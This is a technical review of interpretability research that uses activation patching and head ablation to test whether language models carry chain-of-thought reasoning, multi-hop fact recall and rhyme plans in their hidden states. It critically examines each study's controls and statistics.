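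The way the heads were selected could also explain the result. For each pair of problems, the experimenters repeated the search and chose the heads that moved the recipient closest to its own reasoning run. The recipient's expected answer therefore influenced the choice, even though the donor was never given the recipient's problem. With 336 heads and several parts of speech to choose from, some outputs will favour the right token by chance. Selecting the heads on some problems and testing them on others would remove this advantage.

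Donor leakage could explain the additional recovery from same-problem donors. Written reasoning normally states the result before the final answer, so a head output copied from that number could supply the answer. Copying only from tokens before the final result would test this.

Random activations had almost no effect, which rules out the simplest explanation, that any disturbance would work. But the random search had fewer chances to find a patch that worked by luck, because it had only one vector to try for each head, while the real search had one for each combination of head and part of speech.

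### Removing the selected heads

Dura and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero. In runs with written reasoning, they did this at every generated token. They also tested direct answers and bare equations such as "14 + 312 =". The table shows accuracy for heads selected by divergence.

| Heads set to zero | Equations | Direct answers | Written reasoning |
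|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Selected with same-problem donors | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Selected with donors from other problems | 6.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Selected with random activations | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Chosen at random | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

When the experimenters removed the selected heads, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 65.6% to zero. It fell to 37.5% when they removed an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Based on these figures alone, the selected heads seem to carry the reasoning.

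The results for heads selected with random activations weaken that claim considerably. Selecting heads by the effects of random vectors, rather than reasoning states, favours heads where any change has a large effect. Removing these heads still lowered accuracy to 12.5%. Selection without any information from the reasoning therefore reproduces two thirds of the accuracy difference between removing randomly chosen heads and removing the targeted ones.

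The remaining 12.5 percentage points correspond to four of the 32 problems. Since the model solved none of the problems without the targeted heads, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125. The difference is larger for heads selected by margin recovery, where the model solved two problems without the targeted heads and nine without the control heads. The p-value is between 0.016 and 0.065, depending on how many problems the model solved in both conditions.

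The experiment shows that the selected heads matter for the model's output, but it is weak evidence that they specialise in reasoning. Dura and colleagues say that the control can pick out heads sensitive to disturbance, and that the selected heads don't form a pure reasoning circuit. Without these heads, the model sometimes corrupted numbers, left out the phrase that introduces the answer, or mixed in material from the worked example. Any of these errors lowers accuracy, even if the heads carry no intermediate results.

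The locations of the heads are also hard to interpret. Between 70% and 76% of the targeted selections were in the middle layers, and layer 14 was the most common. But layer 14 was also the most common when the experimenters used random activations, so the output may simply be sensitive to changes there. The randomly chosen heads matched the targeted ones in number but not in layer, and a fairer baseline would match both.

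### Single states that lead to a correct answer

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, published in April 2026, Houman Mehrafarin, Amit Parekh and Ioannis Konstas patched whole residual vectors instead of head outputs. They ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. They prompted each model to reason step by step in the donor run and to give only the final number in the recipient run.

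Each patch copied the state of one reasoning token to the last position of the recipient prompt, at the same layer. The model then generated freely, usually up to 400 tokens. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every reasoning token in about half of the layers, one patch at a time. They chose the last position because patches there changed the original answer most in a preliminary test on 64 problems.

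With reasoning, LLaMA solved 84.6% of the problems and Qwen solved 89.2%. With the direct prompt, LLaMA solved 8.7% and Qwen solved 19.8%. For 99.5% of problems in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen, at least one patch produced the correct answer.

These high figures depend on very many attempts. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded in LLaMA, or 650 per problem. About a quarter of all patches succeed, so each problem received roughly 2,500 patches. If the attempts were independent, even a 0.2% success rate per patch would recover 99% of problems. The share of patches that succeed is therefore more informative than the share of problems with at least one success.

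Mehrafarin and colleagues used those 65,000 successful patches to check whether the content of the donor states mattered. They replaced each donor vector $d$ with a vector $d'$ of the same length that pointed partly or wholly in a random direction:

$$d' = \alpha d + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\lVert d \rVert\, r.$$

Here $r$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $d$, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between $d$ and $d'$.

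| Similarity to the donor state | Patches that still gave the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 20.7% |

The steady decline is good evidence that most individual successes depend on the direction of the donor state. But random vectors still gave about 13,500 correct answers, an average of 135 per problem. The control doesn't measure how many problems had at least one such success, which is the figure to compare with 99.5%. It also leaves out patches that had originally failed, so it doesn't give the overall success rate of random vectors.

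### Carrying a solution or starting the reasoning?

After a patch, the model often wrote out its working despite the instruction to show no steps. In LLaMA, the answer was correct in 62.5% of cases where the patch led to full written reasoning and 51.8% of cases where it led mainly to equations. When the patched model gave only a final answer, it was correct 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% without a patch.

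The table breaks the LLaMA results down by the donor token's position in the reasoning.

| Position of the donor token | All patches: correct | Patches followed by full reasoning | Patches followed by only an answer | Correct when followed by only an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 33.6% | 21.9% | 32.9% | 9.1% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 13.9% | 40.0% | 8.8% |
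| Last quarter | 22.0% | 9.8% | 48.6% | 15.3% |

Early states led to the most successes, and Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that information for solving the problem is concentrated there. However, multiplying the frequency of each type of output by its success rate suggests that the model wrote out new working in about nine in ten successes from the first quarter. The patched state may only have started the model reasoning, and the model then solved the problem in the usual way.

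Patches after the last layer make this explanation especially plausible. Such a patch leaves the key-value cache unchanged, so it can affect the answer only through the first token the model writes. With greedy decoding, this is the token that the donor state predicted in the original reasoning. Appending that token to the recipient prompt would have the same effect. Yet in Qwen, the last layer had the highest success rate, at 35.3%.

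This shows that a patch can reach the highest success rate in the experiment while transferring only the choice of one written token. It doesn't prove that patches in lower layers work the same way. Forcing the same tokens without a patch would be the right baseline for the other layers.

The effect of the generation limit fits this explanation. When a patched model could generate fewer than 25 tokens, it had little room to reason, and states from the last quarter recovered the most problems, but only after a search over at least 50 sites. With more room, a single site in the first quarter recovered 71% of problems at one limit and 80% at a longer one, while the best single site in any later quarter recovered at most 24%. The 80% is close to LLaMA's normal accuracy with written reasoning, as we would expect if the patch turned the direct prompt into a reasoning prompt.

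### Which layers and tokens work best

In LLaMA, 19.6% of patches in the early layers succeeded, compared with 31.4% in the middle layers and 30.0% in the late ones. In Qwen, the rate rose from 24.9% in the early layers to 27.9% in the middle layers and 33.8% in the late ones.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also sorted the donor tokens by their role in the reasoning. The table shows the success rates for some of the roles.

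| Role of the donor token | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Entity, such as "Janet" or "ducks" | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Words without a special role, such as "the" | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Operator, such as + | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Result of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Input to a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

They conclude that language tokens carry more of what is needed to solve the problem than mathematical tokens do. Another possible explanation is that the patches lead to different types of output. In LLaMA, 30.4% of patches from verbs led to full written reasoning, while 69% to 81% of patches from number roles led to only a final answer. A state that makes the model begin a sentence would therefore do better than one that makes it begin with a number, even if neither contained the solution. The high rate for words such as "the" fits this explanation.

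One result supports the original interpretation. Even when patches from numbers led to full reasoning, the answers were correct less often than after patches from language tokens. But a token's position in the reasoning also affects success, not just its role.

The role labels may also be off by one token. Mehrafarin and colleagues give ten examples of successful patches in LLaMA, five of them in layer 13 or above. In all five, the new text begins with the labelled donor word, such as "find" or "splitting". One of these patches, labelled "increases", was made after the last layer, so the first new word must be the donor state's own prediction. The saved state therefore seems to come from the position before "increases", unless the printed output includes the donor word for context. If all the labels are shifted this way, the verb category contains states that are about to produce a verb.

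### States from failed reasoning

LLaMA's written reasoning led to a wrong answer on 211 problems. For all but six of these, at least one patch from the failed reasoning produced the correct answer. On average, 12.6% of the patches for such a problem succeeded, with a median of 8.1%. Successful patches were more common when the original reasoning was correct. If we picked one problem of each kind at random, the one with correct reasoning would have the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time.

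Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that a model can hold the information it needs for the right answer even while its reasoning goes wrong. In one of their examples, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. In its original reasoning, the model used 0.145 instead of 1.45 and got 29 pears. After a patch, it calculated 45% of 200, added that to 200 to get 290 pears, and gave the correct total of 490 fruits.

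The donor state may have held a better plan for this calculation. But the patched model also got a second attempt from a new starting point, and it wrote out the correct calculation in full. With thousands of attempts per problem, some will avoid the original mistake. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of new attempts without donor states, for example by forcing different opening words.

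Reasoning states from another problem would make an even better control, because they could still prompt the model to reason but couldn't supply the solution to the problem being tested. Dura and colleagues found that activations from another problem had much of the effect of activations from the same problem, although they used a smaller model and patched heads instead of whole states.

### When the answer forms, and how much later steps matter

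The accuracy of LLaMA's answers without working suggests when the result becomes available. It stays near the unpatched level for the first three quarters of the reasoning and rises to 15.3% in the last. This rise would be expected if the model works out the answer along the way, but it could also be leakage, because the model may already have written the result by the last quarter. Dura and colleagues cite a 2026 study of multi-step arithmetic by Keito Kudo and colleagues, which also concludes that models calculate the answer step by step as they write.

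Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the importance of each step by changing the text. They altered one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", removed all the steps after it, and measured how much the margin of the correct answer fell:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

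LD is the margin divided by a measure of how widely the model's logits normally vary. If LD falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the correct answer's margin grew after the change.

Ye and colleagues used 100 examples per task and called the step with the highest average score the reasoning horizon. They report that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and that later steps have little effect or do harm. The table gives this step and its relative position for each model.

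| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall within the stated range. In two of the three models, the peak on PrOntoQA is at the last step, so there are no later steps whose influence could decay.

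The method also removes every step after the altered one, so altering step 3 of 8 removes five other steps and altering step 8 removes none. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the model doesn't rely on the altered step or that the earlier steps were already enough. Keeping the later steps would separate these explanations, but any later step that repeats the correct value could then hide the effect of the alteration.

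The average scores vary by task and model. On GSM8K they were 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek and 61.5 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA they were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5 respectively, although all three models solved at least 99% of the problems. Gemma evidently didn't need the full written reasoning for these logic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise found that their models didn't need latent steps on PrOntoQA.

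The bracket task shows how difficult it is to separate the information in a hidden state from the information in the text. At each step, the model has to track the stack depth, which is the number of brackets still open. A linear probe decoded this depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although the model solved none of the problems. Ye and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model represents and what it uses. But each written step includes the depth, and the probe used the state at the end of the step, so it may only have recovered the depth the model had just written.

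### Why the findings differ

In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, the earliest states help most, while in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the most important steps come late. Much of this difference comes from the methods, and both results can be true of the same model on the same problem. A direct-answer run has no reasoning yet, so a state that makes the model start reasoning helps. When a run already contains written reasoning, the model can read its latest results from the text, so an error in those results can have a large effect.

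Single patches had large effects in Mehrafarin and colleagues' study and almost none in Dura and colleagues' study, at least partly because the first replaced a whole residual vector and the second replaced the output of one of 336 heads. Mehrafarin and colleagues also let the model generate freely, and patching helped little when their models gave only an answer. Dura and colleagues measured only the next token after "The answer is", where the model has no chance to start reasoning. The models also differ greatly in size, which may explain some of the difference.

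The score also depends on the task. Ye and colleagues used the same procedure throughout, but Llama scored 96.7 on GSM8K and 20.6 on PrOntoQA. The gap between Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA shows that the score depends on the model too.

None of these studies directly tests whether the states carry more information than the text. An experimenter could test this by giving the direct-answer run the donor's written reasoning up to the patched token, without a patch. If the text alone works as well as the patched state, a successful patch is not evidence that the state holds information missing from the text. When the donor's reasoning fails, the experimenter can cut the text just before the first mistake and let the model continue.

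The experimenter can also make the text and states disagree. For Ann's problem, the recipient would keep the written step "3 + 4 = 7", but a joint patch would replace the states at all of that step's tokens with states from "3 + 6 = 9". If the patch started above the embedding, the layers below it would still represent the recipient's own text. If the model then wrote 14, it would have followed the text or the original prompt, whereas 18 would show that the patched states had overridden the text.

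## Multi-step computation without reasoning tokens

When a language model answers immediately, it has no written reasoning or latent steps to patch. It must compute any intermediate result while processing the prompt, so experimenters look for that result across prompt positions and layers. This is easiest in tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as inferring a rule from examples, combining two facts or preparing a rhyme.

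### A circuit with three stages

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, by Melissa Wessel, studies prompts that teach an abstract rule through examples of three arbitrary words each. Under the ABA rule, a prompt might contain "lamp river lamp" and end with "stone cloud", which the model should complete with "stone". Under the ABB rule, the answer would be "cloud". In 2025, Yang and colleagues had traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. The table lists the heads that most consistently ranked highest in Gemma 2-2B.

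| Stage | What the heads do | Position | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Turn words into variables such as A and B | Third word of each example | 6.1, 6.2, 8.1 |
| Induction | Continue the pattern of variables | End of the prompt | 12.1, 14.0, 14.1, 15.0 |
| Retrieval | Find the word that the predicted variable stands for | End of the prompt | 18.6, 20.7, 22.4 |

Wessel ranked the heads by patching them one at a time. For the first two stages, the donor and recipient prompts followed different rules. For retrieval, they followed the same rule but had different answers. On the ABB rule, patching head 14.0 shifted the logit difference by 0.9 with one example in the prompts and by 7.4 with ten. Patching heads individually shows which ones matter, but not whether they can do the task together.

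For the joint patch, the donor prompt had ten examples. The recipient prompt had the same final pair of words but only the last of the ten examples, or none. Wessel copied each head's output from the donor run into the recipient run at the position for its stage. Without examples there is no third word, so in that version Wessel patched only the 7 induction and 9 retrieval heads out of Gemma's 208. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule, with each value measured on 200 prompts.

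| Model and examples | No patch | Abstraction | Induction | Induction, shuffled words | Retrieval | All stages | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, one | 16.5% | 19.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, one | 59.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B, one | 27.0% | 57.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B, none | 1.0% | – | 31.0% | 23.0% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 0.5% |
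| Llama 3.1-8B, none | 2.5% | – | 35.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B, none | 0.0% | – | 6.5% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 44.0% | 0.0% |

Patching all stages worked best in every case, and patching an equal number of random heads had little effect. In the shuffled-word control, the donor followed the same rule with entirely different words, so its answer could not help the recipient. When the recipient prompt contained one example, patching from this donor gave the full benefit of patching from a donor with matched words in Llama, 69% of it in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The induction heads therefore carry information about the rule, and in Gemma and Qwen they also carry information about particular words.

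The evidence about the retrieval heads is weaker because the matched donor's answer is also the recipient's correct answer. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have raised Gemma's accuracy to 99%, its ten-example level, well above the observed 88%. But a few heads might copy the answer too weakly to determine the output every time, so the lower figure doesn't rule out leakage.

### Testing the order of the stages

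Separate patches can't show that one stage feeds the next, because patching either induction or retrieval would also help if the two worked in parallel. Patching all stages together gives better evidence that the heads are jointly sufficient, since an early stage may have little effect until the later ones are strong enough. In Gemma, for example, patching the abstraction heads alone added only 3 percentage points.

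Patching all the stages doesn't test their order, because the induction heads can no longer affect the patched retrieval heads. Gemma's accuracy rises from 67% when only the retrieval stage is patched to 88% when all stages are, so the extra gain must come through paths that bypass the patched retrieval heads.

To test a chain, the experimenter has to activate an early stage and block a later one in the same run. Wessel did this with a function vector, a sum of average head outputs that represents the rule. On ABA prompts without examples, adding the vector at layer 12, at 25 times its normal size, raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was 13% when she also set the retrieval heads to zero, and 65% when she set the induction heads to zero instead. On the ABB rule, blocking the induction heads made no difference.

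We would expect this if the vector replaces much of the induction stage's output and the retrieval heads then read it. But the vector comes from 29 heads, so it may carry more information than the induction stage's output does. Wessel also doesn't report the effect of blocking nine random heads after adding the vector, which would show how much damage comes from blocking any nine heads.

### Adding one to a sum

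To continue the pattern in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model has to add the numbers and then add 1. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced the second step in Gemma-2 9B. They copied head outputs from a donor run with ordinary sums, then measured how far each patch moved the model's preference from 7 back to 6.

The first step was path patching, changing only one head's direct connection to the output at a time. Ten heads had an effect of more than 2%, and the strongest, head 39.7, reached 27%. Four of the ten are in the last two layers and mostly attend to their own position. The other six attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the examples. Patching the connections into these six identified eight more heads, which attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it.

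This suggests how the +1 reaches the answer. At the first equals sign the model predicts 2, but the next token is 3. The eight heads encode this discrepancy at the 3, the six carry it to the last equals sign, and the final four help produce the answer. Path patching identifies the heads and their connections, and the heads' attention patterns indicate the token positions.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six middle heads at once, using prompts with 16 examples. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

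The patch therefore removes the +1 but leaves the ordinary sum, 6, as we would expect if the model adds first and adjusts the result later. But the donor's answer was also 6, so its head outputs could have favoured that answer. A donor ending in "2+5=" would distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered 6, the sum must have come from the recipient run.

The six heads also have different effects. Ye and colleagues added head outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model only has to repeat the number. Head 39.7 favoured the next number up, head 32.1 favoured all larger digits, and two weaker heads outside the six suppressed the original number or the one below it. Nine heads together produced a clear +1. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in three other models, but acknowledge that their circuit doesn't perfectly reproduce the full model's behaviour.

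Patching the same heads also reveals a shortcut in base-8 addition. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, while the ordinary sum is 41. The model seems to calculate the ordinary sum first and then sometimes add 2, but this second step is wrong because it doesn't reliably detect when a change is needed. The model left the ordinary sum unchanged in 83 of 100 cases where only the last digit needed changing, and altered a digit in 7 of 100 cases where nothing needed changing. With the six heads patched, it always gave the ordinary sum.

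### Combining two facts

To name the capital of the country Lyon is in, a model can first identify France, the bridge entity, and then retrieve Paris. It can also connect Lyon with Paris directly. When Merin replaced the country representation with one for a different country, the answer often changed to that country's capital, which supports the first route for the model tested.

Earlier work focused on when the model finds the bridge entity. In 2024, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which copies a state from a late layer into an earlier layer at the same position in a new run. If the model identifies France too late, the layers that retrieve capitals may already have run. Back-patching lets them run again with France available. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that back-patching corrected many failures caused by a late first step.

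Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, and the search can involve many attempts. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some patches may work by luck. Back-patching states from unrelated questions in the same number of layer pairs would measure how often that happens.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) tests a related explanation in models that process images. Three LLaVA models couldn't use the early layers that their underlying language models use to recall facts about a named entity. The experimenters therefore took the MLP outputs at all of the entity's token positions from the language model and patched them into the image model's early layers. They compared this joint patch with back-patching and with patches at random positions.

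The bridge entity may also be present in a form that the second step can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that patching the bridge token couldn't produce the answer for combinations unlike those in training. It proposed adding training examples that map an entity to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the same entity's state from a question that needs only one fact. It tracked how often this worked during training and concluded that models learn to combine facts as their representations of an entity become more alike across contexts.

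### Sequence, lookup or shortcut?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models process longer chains of facts in order. They placed hidden states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt and checked which entities appeared in the output. For two-fact questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. For four-fact questions in Llama, on average, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6.

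This order suggests that the model can retrieve a later entity without first identifying the earlier ones. However, the separate prompt runs the state through more layers, and those layers may complete the retrieval. The original state may therefore not have contained the answer.

Liu and colleagues also patched noised states into correct runs, one position and layer at a time. In GPT-J, patching early-layer states near the end of the prompt had larger effects than patching those at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama, patching at the subject had larger effects. Liu and colleagues interpret the early-layer states as an intuition-like signal that can support shortcuts. The GPT-J results for four-fact questions are based on only 42 questions, and a single patch can't show whether this signal replaces the bridge entity or supplements it.

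A better test is to change the bridge entity and predict the new answer. *CaKE* (2025) swaps either the bridge entity or the second relation and checks whether the model gives the answer that follows from the swap. In the Lyon question, we could patch in the bridge state from a question about the currency of the country Osaka is in. An answer of "Tokyo" would show that the model applied "capital" to Japan, while "yen" would suggest that the donor's answer had leaked through.

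An answer of "Paris" would be harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or identified France again from the unpatched states. We could repeat the patch while blocking attention from the last position to "Lyon" in the lower layers. If the answer then changed to "Tokyo", a direct route from "Lyon" had been masking the bridge entity's effect.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses a donor whose chain has the same entities as the recipient's at every step but one. In a two-fact version, the donor could be "the birthplace of the painter of *Water Lilies*". Its bridge entity is Monet, but its answer is Paris, as in the Lyon question. Patching a state that represents Monet into the Lyon question should make "Paris" less likely, whereas patching a state that already holds the answer should not. The experimenter can therefore locate each step without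 mistaking a leaked answer for success. The study concludes that its models look up the entities one after another in successive layers.

Real questions allow more shortcuts than specially constructed ones. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions with direct shortcuts. Experimenters should therefore exclude those questions before treating a correct answer as evidence of two-step computation.

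### Planning a rhyme

When a model writes the second line of a couplet, it needs a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares this word at the line break. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

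In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested open models with prompt pairs such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activations at either the last word or the line break from the second prompt into the first, then let the model write freely. The table shows how often the model rhymed with the second prompt's last word after they patched one position in all layers.

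| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three of the larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. Single-layer patches in that model show the information moving from the last word to the line break around layer 30, where the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply. The effect of patching the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. States from an unrelated sentence, patched in at the last word, almost never produced the donor's rhyme.

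Moving the rhyme information from the last word to the line break depends on several attention heads. Patching any one of them at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top two or three had almost none. Patching the top five together produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of trials. Ma and Rui also changed only the last word's state, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and patched those outputs into an ordinary run. This produced the rhyme in 57% of trials, which is 90% of the rate for patching the whole residual vector. Patching random sets of heads never produced the donor's rhyme.

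As in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, the jump between three and five heads may only reflect the threshold for changing the answer. The results also come from only five prompt pairs with 20 samples each. The 95% interval for the 63% peak is 48% to 78%, so the difference between 46% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues examined how the model uses the rhyme at later tokens. They steered Gemma2 9B at the line break, recorded the outputs of two attention heads at a later word, and patched both into an unsteered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word. These heads attend to the end of the first line while the model writes the second, whereas Ma and Rui's five heads move the rhyme information to the line break. The two studies therefore describe the beginning and end of a similar process, though in different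 models.

A patch can also disturb a plan without replacing it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) patched the whole residual vector at a planning site from a prompt that naturally leads to another rhyme. The logit of the original top word fell by 9.72, but the target word never became the top choice. The target normally trailed by about 25 logits, so its logit could have risen a lot without making it the top choice, but the fall in the original word's logit doesn't show whether the target's logit rose.

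### Does the plan shape the words before it?

A model might store a rhyme sound and use it only at the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore call something planning only if the representation causes the model to write both the later word and the words that prepare for it.

Researchers found a simple case in Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Suppressing features related to "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. When the researchers strengthened these features but held all others fixed, the effect was much weaker. The influence must therefore pass largely through intermediate features, such as those that favour "a" or "an". Combining the two interventions tests a sequence of steps, as blocking the retrieval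 heads did.

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the steered models were equally likely to produce it after their original wording, so the words they wrote under steering didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 does little backward planning in couplets.

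Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion for 23 models, including some Qwen3 models. They removed the first line and the rhyming word at the end of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the preceding words must have favoured that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme in their comparison, which may have hidden a smaller contribution from the wording. Running both tests on the same couplets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.
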